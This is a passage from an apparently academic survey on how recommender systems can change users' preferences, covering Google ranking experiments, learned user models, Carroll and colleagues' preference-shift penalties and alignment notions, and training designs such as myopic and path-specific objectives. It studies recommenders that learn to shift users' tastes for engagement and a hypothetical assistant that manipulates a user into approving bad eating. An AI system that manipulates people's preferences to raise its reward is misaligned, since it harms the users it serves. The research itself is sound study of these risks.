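Here z(u) is the user's current data, such as her weekly minutes of gossip, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm made change f. Suppose a platform could make only two changes. One would add 10 minutes to everyone's viewing. The other would add 30 minutes for half of the viewers and subtract 30 minutes for the rest. The second change leaves total viewing the same but moves each person by 30 minutes, so P is 30.

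An investigator who tests any single change learns that P is at least as large as that change's effect. The investigator doesn't need to explain why people respond or know what the firm is trying to maximize. But a firm with a lot of power may have no use for it, so a high P does not show that the firm has an incentive to change its users.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for online search without Google's cooperation. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly chose an arrangement of the results for each search before the page appeared. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. Moving the top result down one place reduced the share of searches in which people clicked on it from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On the small share of searches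 where Google shows a shopping box, the box, the adverts and a drop of one place together reduced clicks on the top result by 66%.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. The data from an engine that ranked results by raw clicks could therefore support several different orders, much as retraining can settle at a stable point that is not the best one. Google's order did contain information about relevance, since its top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

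The experiment grew out of an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The survey *Performative Prediction* uses the 66% figure to estimate how much of a rival's traffic Google could influence. It assumes that 80% of the rival's search visitors come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the rival is in one of the top two places, and that the average effect is four-fifths of 66%. Multiplying these gives about 30%. The survey calls this a conservative lower bound, but the first two inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

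The volunteers may not be typical, because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited them personally, although the Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places. The results also concern clicks rather than preferences. A user who clicks on the first link because it is first may have the same preferences afterwards.

The design also assumes that rearranging one search does not affect how people behave in the next. That is reasonable when the changes are small, random and unnoticed, but it means the experiment measured how people respond while they still trust Google's usual order. If Google began to put worse results first for everyone, users might learn to look further down the page. Google would then have less power to direct their clicks than the experiment suggests, for the reason Lucas gave.

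## Does a structural model of users remove the incentive to manipulate them?

A structural model of users does not by itself remove the incentive to manipulate them. It can correct a platform's forecasts of how people will respond to a new ranking rule, which is the problem Lucas identified. But the platform may also gain by changing its users, depending on what it rewards its recommender for. If it rewards clicks, and some recommendations make people click more later, a better model of users makes those recommendations easier to find.

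### Two items and two recommendations

In a constructed example, a recommender twice chooses whether to show a user item A or item B, and it earns a point for each click. She clicks on A with probability 0.5, whatever she has seen before. She clicks on B with probability 0.4 the first time she sees it, but seeing it makes her like it more, so the probability is 0.8 after that.

| Items shown | Clicks forecast by a model with fixed tastes | True expected clicks | Value according to her initial tastes |
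|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, then B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, then A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, then B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A recommender that assumes fixed tastes shows A twice and gets the 1.0 clicks it forecast. Its forecast for B is wrong, but it never shows B, so it collects no data that would expose the mistake. If an engineer gives it the correct model, it shows B twice and gets 1.2 clicks, and the user ends up with a taste she didn't have before.

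The platform could keep the correct model and change the reward, so that each item counts only for what it was worth to her at the start. B twice is then worth 0.8, and A twice again has the higher value. These values match the forecasts of the model with fixed tastes, because that model values every item by her initial tastes. The platform had protected her only by accident, because its model left out changes in her tastes, and that protection ended when the engineer corrected the model.

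The gain from changing her grows with time. Over 30 recommendations, showing only B brings 23.6 clicks and showing only A brings 15. But we can't tell from the click counts whether changing her is manipulation. B might be a gossip channel or a course in music theory, and she might be glad to have found it.

Platforms already reward recommenders for what users do later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards, used in several parts of Pinterest, that credit recommendations when users engage more deeply in a session or adopt uses beyond their established interests. In live experiments, these rewards improved engagement and retention. Someone who came for recipes may be pleased to take up gardening, but a reward of this kind can also credit an item for an interest that the item itself created.

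### Influence without planning

A recommender that maximizes only the chance of the next click can also end up showing B to most users. It picks A for a new user, because new users click on A 50% of the time and on B 40% of the time. Suppose it also shows B on a random 2% of occasions, to keep learning. In the logs, people who have seen B before click on it 80% of the time, so once the recommender has retrained on these logs, it shows B to anyone who has seen it once. After 100 recommendations per user, the random trials will have shown B to 87% of users.

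When this recommender first showed B, it got no credit for the later clicks, so its incentive to change people stayed hidden, in Krueger and colleagues' sense. Users' tastes changed anyway, so ignoring a recommender's influence on people doesn't prevent it.

Short-sightedness gives some protection when changing a user's taste takes a long run of recommendations that earn few clicks. Suppose people acquire the taste for B only after seeing it five times in a row. The chance that five given recommendations are all random trials of B is about one in 300 million, so the myopic recommender would almost never cause the change. A recommender that plans over 30 recommendations would accept five poor ones to get 25 good ones, for a total of 22 clicks instead of 15. Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarizing recommender made a similar trade-off when it showed left-wing users right-wing posts that they seldom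 clicked on.

The bedtime campaign on the short-video platform resembles a chance trial of B in the example. Luo and colleagues think some users already wanted more celebrity clips. That would mean the example's user would have clicked on B 80% of the time all along, and the recommender's estimate of 0.4 was wrong.

Later logs look the same whether the recommender discovered a taste or created it, but people's first responses differ. If 80% of people click the first time they are shown something, the taste was already there, whereas a rate of 40% means it grew afterwards. Use of the short-video platform rose during the campaign week itself, which is consistent with an existing taste, although a week may also be long enough for a new one to develop.

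### Predicting how preferences will change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to predict such changes before a platform releases a new recommender. They start with logs of the lists users saw and the items they chose. The logs don't record preferences, so the researchers connect preferences to choices by assuming a version of the logit formula that economists use for discrete choices.

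A transformer reads a user's history and estimates the probability that she now has each possible set of preferences. The choice rule converts this estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices people made. To predict well throughout a user's history, the network has to learn how her preferences change after different recommendations.

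The researchers can then test a recommender that nobody has used. They estimate a user's current preferences, let the new recommender choose a list, simulate her choice, add both to her history and repeat. They average many such runs to forecast how her preferences would change. They can also estimate from her later behaviour what she wanted at the start, then simulate how a different recommender would have changed her preferences.

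A forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid having to define bad changes by naming a few paths that they trust, which they call safe shifts, and flagging recommenders that take users far from them. They use two such paths:

- The user's preferences stay as they were at the start.
- Her preferences develop as they would with a recommender that picks items at random. The researchers call these natural preference shifts and treat them as an approximation to having no recommender.

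They measure the distance from a safe path by valuing the items she chose in two ways:

distance = total value of her chosen items under her actual preferences − total value of the same items under the safe preferences

In the two-item example, showing the user B twice is worth 1.2 by her actual tastes and 0.8 by her initial ones, a distance of 0.4. A random recommender would have shown her B at the first step half the time, so her natural chance of clicking on B at the second step is 0.6. Using that chance for the second step, showing B twice is worth 1.0, and the distance falls to 0.2.

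Carroll and colleagues train a safer recommender by adding up the value of its items under users' current, initial and natural preferences, with equal weights. In the example, recommending A twice and recommending B twice both score 3.0. Slightly more weight on the initial and natural preferences would favour A, and slightly less would favour B. A penalty of this kind reduces what the recommender gains from influencing users, but it prevents the influence only if its weight is large enough.

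### The results in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences. They represented each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user was the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if opposite. The users' preferences began near 130°. Users chose more consistently if their preferences were near 80°, and most consistently near 270°, which made them more profitable to serve there. Their preferences tended to drift towards ones that would make them enjoy their expected feed more, an assumption adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences.

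The table shows the average total value of the items each user chose. In this first test, the researchers trained and assessed the recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked.

| Preferences used to value the items | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
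| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by driving users into one narrow region of the circle. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far.

The penalty kept users much closer to the safe paths. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though it put engagement below the myopic recommender's. The penalized recommender's items also suited people's initial preferences better than their current ones, which would serve someone poorly if she had changed for her own reasons.

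A real platform wouldn't know how its users work, so the researchers repeated the test with a user model learned from 7,500 simulated histories. They trained two recommenders entirely inside this model and then tested them on the simulated users.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Value under initial preferences | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Value under natural preferences | −1.83 | 4.43 |
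| Sum of the three, true | 3.36 | 15.52 |
| Sum of the three, as estimated by the learned model | 7.17 | 15.15 |

This is close to a direct test of whether a user model removes the incentive to manipulate users, because both recommenders learned from the same model and differed only in their rewards. One learned to move people far from their initial preferences, without any contact with users during training, while the other learned to leave their preferences mostly unchanged.

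The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate for the harmful one was more than twice the true figure, while its estimate for the safer, penalized one was nearly right. This may be because half of the logs came from a recommender that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time, much like the random recommender that defines natural shifts. The penalized recommender probably kept users in situations that these logs covered, while the harmful one did not. If so, the forecasts were least reliable for the harmful recommender, which a platform would most need to detect.

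Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will be varied enough, because platforms have used many different recommenders. But if all of these were built to increase engagement, the logs may contain little evidence of how people's preferences develop without that pressure. The Indian platform that gave some users randomly chosen posts has unusually useful data for this purpose.

The choice rule is another weak point. A moderately wrong rule did little harm in the simulation, but real clicks can be harder to interpret. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs, so Alice is more likely to read an article about national politics next.

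Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which a reinforcement learning system could get more reward by changing people. Their results therefore show that a learned user model can serve either purpose, but not how often recommenders manipulate people on real platforms.

### A government with the right model

Economists had already found that a correct model does not guarantee good policy. Lucas had described governments that choose bad policies because their models are wrong. A year later, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) described a government that knows exactly how the economy works and wants what the public wants, but still gets poor results.

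One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. The government would prefer no houses and no dams there. But once people have built houses, the government's best choice is to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. It would have done better with a law against building on the plain.

The same problem arises with inflation. In the earlier example of Sargent's government, unemployment equals 5 minus unexpected inflation, both in percent, and the government wants to minimize inflation² + unemployment². This time the government understands that only unexpected inflation affects unemployment.

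| | Inflation | Unemployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect zero inflation and get it | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| People expect zero inflation and the government surprises them | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| People expect the government to do what suits it best | 5 | 5 | 50 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government can halve its loss by breaking the promise. People who understand this won't believe it. If they expect 2.5% inflation, the government's best choice is 3.75%, and if they expect 3.75%, its best choice is higher still. The process stops at 5%, where raising inflation above what people expect would do more harm than good. Unemployment ends up the same as if the government had kept its promise, but inflation is higher.

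Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott stress that the bad result occurs even when the government considers the whole future, because it cannot bind its later decisions and people's behaviour today depends on what they expect those decisions to be. They therefore favoured rules over discretion. A government that had to keep prices stable would have a loss of 25 instead of 50.

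They also considered governments that don't know the true model and keep re-estimating it after each change of policy, much as a platform retrains. In most of their examples, re-estimation led to the same inferior policy, and in some it made the economy less stable.

A platform can face the same problem with its promises. The gossip viewer from earlier watches a clip 60% of the time when each view brings two more gossip clips into her feed. By the same formula, she would watch 73% of the time if she were sure that watching had no effect on her feed. The platform might like to promise her this, but once she has watched, her click is useful information, and a platform that wants engagement will be tempted to use it. She knows this, so she keeps avoiding clips she would have enjoyed.

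A better model does not remove the temptation for either a government or a platform, and even lets them calculate how large the best surprise would be. In Kydland and Prescott's model, the public anticipates the government's temptation, which leaves the government worse off and gives it a reason to commit to a policy in advance. A platform has the same reason to commit only to the extent that its users see what it is doing.

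### Why users may be easier to fool

The assumption of rational expectations rules out steady deception. Under it, people may make large mistakes, but they don't keep erring in the same direction, because they would notice the pattern and adjust. Sargent, in an Econlib introduction to the idea, compares it to Abraham Lincoln's remark that "you cannot fool all of the people all of the time". If a government announced zero inflation every year and delivered 2.5%, people would soon expect 2.5%.

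This protection depends on what the public knows. Kydland and Prescott assume that private citizens, or the people who advise them, know as much about the structure of the economy as the government does. Sargent (2008), in *Evolution and Intelligent Design*, notes that modern theories of optimal policy rely heavily on the assumption that everyone shares the same beliefs. The assumption is somewhat plausible for inflation, which newspapers report every month and banks and unions pay experts to forecast. It is less plausible for a recommender, because each user sees only her own feed and nobody publishes a forecast of it.

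Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) modelled what can happen when the platform knows more than the user. The platform offers her one product at a time, and she slowly learns how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are. As Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation* explains, the platform can learn which products are glossy from the experiences of similar users, while the user has to find out for herself.

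Acemoglu and colleagues find that when a platform can predict which products will seem better to a user than they are, the user benefits if that false impression fades quickly, because the platform can't exploit it for long. If the impression lasts, the platform can profit by promoting low-quality products that look good, which harms the user. A larger choice of products can increase the harm by giving the platform more of these to offer. The results come from a theoretical model, so they show when such manipulation would be profitable, not how common it is.

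Rational expectations also protect people only from mistakes. The user who acquires a taste for B may make none, because she may correctly expect to enjoy B every time. She would then never be disappointed, so experience alone would give her no sign that the recommender had changed her and no reason to resist.

Users can still protect themselves by consuming less of what a recommender offers, as they do in the model of *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025). In the long run, the recommendations stop affecting their opinions directly, and under some conditions users prefer this to carrying on as before, even though they see less content. But real users first have to notice that the recommendations are changing their opinions.

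### Can anyone forecast the effects of deception?

Lucas doubted that a structural model removes the incentive to manipulate people. His theory of household spending predicts how people respond to a policy from how they would revise their expected income. He wrote that if a policy depends on deliberately fooling people, it is unclear how to apply the theory, so their response is impossible to forecast.

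A platform can get around part of this difficulty by observing how people respond, even if it doesn't know what they believe. It can show a misleading headline to a thousand users and count the clicks. A network trained on many such trials might then predict which headlines will mislead which people, without a theory of their expectations.

Lucas's doubt is stronger over longer periods. The first clicks on misleading headlines come from people who still trust them. How those people behave later depends on when they discover the deception and what they conclude about the platform, just as Google's users learned to ignore adverts after seeing bad ones. A user model trained on short trials may therefore overestimate what manipulation will earn. That gives the platform more reason to try it, and users are harmed before the platform discovers its mistake.

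### What a platform cannot do without a model

The best argument for structural models of users is that nobody can control an influence they cannot measure. In the two-item example, a platform that records only clicks sees 1.2 instead of 1.0 and concludes that the recommender has improved. It can't tell that the user changed without an estimate of what she wanted before. To measure how much the recommender contributed to the change, it also needs an estimate of what she would have wanted without the recommender, which logs can't provide because they record only what happened.

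Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, argue that designers should write down explicitly how a system changes its users and how they change it. They give a simple example about boredom. A viewer's attention is replenished by good videos and otherwise fades:

attention tomorrow = 0.5 × attention today + quality of today's video

watch time = quality × attention

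If quality is always 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If the platform then cuts quality to 0.5, watch time falls to 1 on the first day and keeps falling towards 0.5 as attention fades. A one-day test would show a loss of half, but the eventual loss is three-quarters. With the model, the platform can predict the full loss before it makes the change.

Dean and colleagues list four uses for such models: building realistic simulators, monitoring a system in operation, anticipating the effects of a change and controlling those effects. Monitoring can be useful even when the model is wrong, because an auditor has to write an assumption down before testing it. They cite a study that tested a common assumption in recommenders, that a user's response to an item stays the same over time, and found that it did not hold.

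They also acknowledge that even when a simulator accounts for how recommendations change viewers, reinforcement learning can unintentionally manipulate viewers' preferences because it optimizes reward so aggressively. They cite the work of Carroll and colleagues as an example, in which the unpenalized recommender learned to manipulate preferences from the same model that made the penalty possible.

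A more recent proposal also needs such a model. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose regulating AI systems' influence on people's preferences over time. They would limit this influence by comparing the path those preferences take with the path they would take under a baseline policy. As with safe shifts, at least one of the two paths has to be forecast.

Even with perfect forecasts, a platform would have to decide which changes in a user's interests are acceptable. The model can show that a recommender raised someone's interest in B from 0.4 to 0.8, and that a random feed would have raised it to 0.6 on average, but not whether she is better off.

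## What can serve as the standard when preferences themselves change?

Economists who build structural models usually hold people's tastes fixed. This helps them predict behaviour under a new policy, as explained earlier. It also lets them measure welfare, because a policy is better for someone if it gives her more of what she wants. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls tastes indispensable to both tasks.

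If a recommender can change tastes, a model may still predict behavior well but no longer measure welfare. In the two-item example from the previous section, a user clicks on item B with probability 0.4 the first time she sees it and 0.8 after that. If that pattern is policy-invariant, the platform can forecast her clicks under a new ranking rule, but B's value to her still depends on which tastes are used to measure it. Seeing B twice is worth 0.8 by her original tastes and 1.6 by her new ones. Seeing A twice is worth 1.0 by either, so B is worse than A by her original tastes and better by her new ones.

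### Fixed tastes underneath the changing ones

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists should never need to say that tastes have changed. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On their account, people use songs or drugs, together with their own time and skill, to produce what they actually want, such as musical appreciation or euphoria.

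Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two. Experience has halved the price of appreciation, measured in hours. If demand is sensitive to price (an elasticity of 1.5), the listener will want 2.8 times as much appreciation and spend 41% more time on music, although her taste for appreciation hasn't changed. With heroin, past use makes each dose less effective, which raises the price of euphoria. If that price doubles and demand is insensitive to it (an elasticity of 0.5), the user gets 29% less euphoria but takes 41% more heroin. These figures are illustrative, but Stigler and Becker describe the same pattern.

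A platform could likewise say that the user who came to like B learned how to enjoy it and that her deeper tastes never changed. That would restore a single measure of welfare, by which the recommender made her better off.

Advertising shows why this is too easy. Stigler and Becker argued that an advert leaves people's preferences unchanged but makes them believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product will give them more of what they want, which has the same effect on demand as a price cut. That may be enough to predict sales, but a true advert and a false one can have the same effect on sales, and only the true one helps the customer. A platform would have to know whether a user had acquired a skill or a false belief, and her clicks might be the same in both cases.

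Stigler and Becker said the thesis that tastes are stable could not be proved directly, and they defended it as a more productive way to do economics. An economist can always explain a change in behavior without a change in tastes by supposing that some unobserved stock of skill or knowledge changed instead. Assuming stable tastes is therefore not evidence that a recommender didn't change its users' tastes.

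### Choosing what to want

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, accept that preferences change and treat the change as partly a person's own decision. People adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. When they consider a new worldview, they judge the life it would lead to partly by the worldview they have now and partly by the one they would have then. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues write the choice as finding the new worldview α′ that maximizes

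(1 − λ) × U(α′, z(α′)) + λ × U(α, z(α′))

α is the person's current worldview, z(α′) is what they would do under the new worldview α′, U is how good that action looks from a given worldview, and λ is the weight on the current worldview.

Suppose the user could choose whether to acquire a taste for B. If she keeps her current taste, she watches A, worth 0.5. If she changes, she watches B, worth 0.8 to the person she would become but 0.4 to the person she is now. With a weight of λ on her current taste, the change scores 0.8 − 0.4λ, so she prefers it if she is flexible enough that λ is below 0.75. A more rigid person would refuse it.

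A platform might therefore ask whether a user would have chosen the change its recommendations cause. But the theory describes how people weigh their present and future selves, not how they should. In the problem the appendix solves, people also end up at one of two extreme worldviews, depending on which side of a threshold they start. A small push from a recommender could move someone across the threshold, and her own choices would then lead her to the opposite extreme.

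### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a framework for comparing possible standards. It extends the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a system observes a state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's state of mind, θ. (Earlier sections used θ for other things.) It covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The process has five parts:

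- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that an action leads to a particular new state of the world and state of mind
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for an event as judged from state of mind θ

A person in any state of mind can judge any event, including one that happens when she is in a different state of mind. For example, she can object today to being manipulated tomorrow, even if she will be happy about it then. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best from every state of mind she could reach.

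In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist when the system shows him the theories, and returns to his ordinary state of mind when it stops showing them.

| Bob's state of mind | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

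Showing him conspiracy theories in all ten rounds is worth −1,000 by his ordinary preferences and 1,000 by a conspiracy theorist's. If each round is judged by the preferences he has at the time, it is worth 800, because he objects only in the first round, while doing nothing would be worth 100.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a programmer can't avoid the problem by treating Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the world, with a single reward that depends on it. Somebody still has to decide which state of mind to use when evaluating each event. The obvious choice is the one Bob is in at the time, which gives the total of 800 and leads the system to recommend the conspiracy theories.

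Carroll and colleagues then tell another story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would side with the ordinary Bob and the energized Diana. No formula that uses only the numbers can give both answers, because the two problems are mathematically identical. A fuller description would distinguish them, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the morally relevant facts for a system that works in many situations.

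### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count. The table applies them to Bob, who starts in his ordinary state of mind, and to Derek, whose case they adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate his life as a poet.

| Notion | Preferences that count | Shows Bob conspiracy theories? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
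|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those at the start | No | Yes |
| Real-time reward | Those at each moment | Yes | No |
| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | No |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | No | Yes |
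| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | No | No |

A system that judges outcomes by people's initial preferences can harm them, even though it ignores later changes in their preferences and so has no obvious reason to cause them. Derek's initial preferences rate a poet's life highly, so the system pushes him into that life and keeps him there, although it makes him miserable. This standard can also hold people to the preferences they started with. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would draw him back if he lost interest. Asking him again every year might not help, because he would keep giving the same answer.

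A recommender that maximizes total clicks over time roughly serves current preferences. Carroll and colleagues proved that, in a simple class of problems where a change of preferences is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change whenever doing so raises the long-run average reward. The two-item example fits this description, since the average is 0.8 clicks per recommendation after the change and at most 0.5 without it. A defender of maximizing total clicks might say that, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more than he loses. This argument requires comparing the satisfaction of his earlier and later selves and adding it up over time, and philosophers and economists dispute both steps.

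Looking only one step ahead rules out plans that take longer, but some harmful influence is rewarded immediately, as when clickbait gets a click and later loses the user's trust. The constrained version is too strict. It forbids any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, so in most of the paper's examples it permits only inaction. A tutor or therapist following it could do very little.

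Final preferences have some appeal as a standard because people often judge better in hindsight. But this standard alone would allow a system to do anything to a person, as long as she approves in the end. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health, if that were easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. She would end up eating badly and truly satisfied. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had proposed a similar standard, under which a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can itself cause people to approve of it.

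The remaining notions use preferences the person may never have. One uses the preferences that would develop through natural shifts, without the system's influence, as the earlier work on safe shifts also did. It can't count an improvement that happens only because of the system, and it fails Derek because he would have stayed ambitious if left alone. Another uses a privileged set of preferences, such as those of a calmer and better-informed version of the person. This works well if the designer picks the right set, but that choice requires a moral judgment.

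Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, judges a policy by the preferences the person would have in every state of mind they could reach. A policy passes if it is at least as good as inaction by the preferences of each state. The system must then choose a passing policy for which no other passing policy is better by one state's preferences without being worse by another's. This extends Pettigrew's test that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a similarly cautious measure of welfare for economics, which roughly ranks option A above option B if people never choose B when both are available.

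Unanimity is hard to get. Even one conspiracy theory lowers the total by 110 from the ordinary Bob's point of view, so the system must do nothing. In Diana's case, it must leave her on the couch. In the two-item example, the result depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means a random feed, any policy that shows B more often than chance is worse by the user's old tastes, and any that shows it less often is worse by her new ones, so the recommender has to show B exactly as often as the random feed would. If inaction means no feed at all, which is worth zero, every possible feed is acceptable.

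These examples are tiny, and the researchers chose the numbers and judged which influence was acceptable. Such examples can show that each rule can go wrong or forbid too much, but not how often this would happen on a real platform. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

### Keeping preferences where they are

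A narrower goal is to leave people's preferences as the system found them. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, studied how a recommender could do this. They represent a user's preferences p and an item q as directions, and her liking for the item as the cosine of the angle between them. Each item she sees moves her preferences:

new p = p + η × (liking for q) × q, rescaled to length 1

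She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes, and η sets the speed. If she likes an item moderately, at 0.5, and η is also 0.5, her liking for it rises to 0.97 after the recommender has shown it to her five times. A recommender designed to get high ratings therefore hardly needs to learn about her. It can keep showing her almost anything she mildly likes until she loves it. Users with varied tastes near the same item all drift towards it, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

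They instead reward the recommender for keeping p close to where it started. A random mix of items whose pulls cancel out can do this, whereas always showing the item nearest to her taste keeps pulling her towards that item. If two items lie 30 degrees on either side of her preferences, the recommender can show each one half the time. She will like both at about 0.87. If it showed only one of them, her liking for that item would eventually approach 1, so keeping her tastes in place means she likes what she sees somewhat less.

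The guarantee requires a suitable range of items around the user's preferences and assumes that each recommendation affects her less over time. The platform must also know her initial preferences, but each item it shows her to learn them may change what she wants. Dean and Morgenstern prove that varied recommendations can in principle reveal her initial preferences, but they leave a practical method for noisy ratings to future work.

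In their model, only recommendations change people's preferences, but real people's preferences also change as they grow up, fall ill or get bored. Even a perfect recommender that held everyone to their starting preferences would resist those changes too. It would have no reason to push Derek into a life he hates, but it would also keep a conspiracy theorist believing what he believed at the start.

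### Asking people what they want to want

People welcome some changes to their preferences. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin mention in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that kept his tastes fixed would deny him the change he wants. They argue that analysing what caused a change can never show whether it was welcome, and that a system must also learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. Someone may also enjoy a film and wish she didn't. People care how a change comes about too, and may welcome a taste they acquired by studying but resent the same taste if a company planted it.

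This supplies some of what the stories of Bob and Diana lacked. Their numbers are identical, but Diana might say she wants to become someone who likes exercise, while Bob would say he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot express such wishes directly and suggest adding them.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should ask for consent before it shows something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show the user the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether she agrees. But to ask for consent honestly, the platform has to predict how the recommendation would change her, so it needs the same kind of user model that would help it manipulate her.

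Her answer can also change. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. Yet they concede that a recommender could first change her meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her permission, though they leave open how easy this would be. Carroll and colleagues cite an argument by the economist David George that people's wishes about their tastes can still serve as a standard if those wishes do not change along with the tastes. But a recommender that needed users' consent to change their tastes and earn more clicks would have an incentive to change their wishes too.

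Alice's instruction to refuse her requests for unhealthy food is a statement of this kind, but she later asks the assistant to disregard it. If the assistant accepts her new answer, it may be acting on a preference that its own months of reassurance produced. But she may also have changed her mind for good reasons, and then holding her to the old instruction would overrule her.

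## Which training designs remove the incentive, and at what cost?

A platform that scores its recommender on how users change has to decide which of their preferences count. It can try to avoid that decision by training the recommender in a way that doesn't reward changing users' preferences.

In a hypothetical example, a recommender chooses one of three feeds for a user today. The ordinary feed does not change her. A feed of useful guides gets fewer clicks today, but she opens the app more often tomorrow because it helped her. A gossip feed also gets fewer clicks today, but it gives her a taste for gossip, so she clicks more on each visit tomorrow.

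| Feed today | Clicks today | Visits tomorrow | Clicks per visit tomorrow | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Guides | 4 | 14 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Gossip | 4 | 10 | 0.9 | 13 |

A recommender that maximizes total clicks shows the user gossip. Suppose the platform's operator is happy to earn more visits through good service but does not want to profit from changing her tastes.

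### No credit for later effects

Myopic training counts only today's clicks, so the recommender picks the ordinary feed. This is the easiest remedy to apply because the platform doesn't need to know how users change. But the recommender stops showing guides as well as gossip, because the extra clicks from both come tomorrow.

Myopic training hides the incentive to change users, in Krueger and colleagues' terms, but users' tastes may still change, as most users' did in the earlier two-item example.

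A company can also bring influence back through the way it selects its systems. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a forecasting system might come to influence outcomes without being trained to, including population-based training, which copies the most successful learners, and economic competition. Suppose a company tests two myopic recommenders and keeps whichever gets more clicks over both days. If one of them shows gossip by mistake, it wins by 13 clicks to 10. A company that refuses to select this way may still lose users to one that does.

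### Leaving the changed user out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designed a score that credits a system for some of its later effects but not others. They call part of the system's environment delicate if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. One example they give is a person's political beliefs.

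Let a be the recommender's action, Z the delicate state (here the user's taste) and U the expected total reward. Ordinary training maximizes

U(a, Z(a))

where Z(a) is the taste she has after action a. The path-specific objective is

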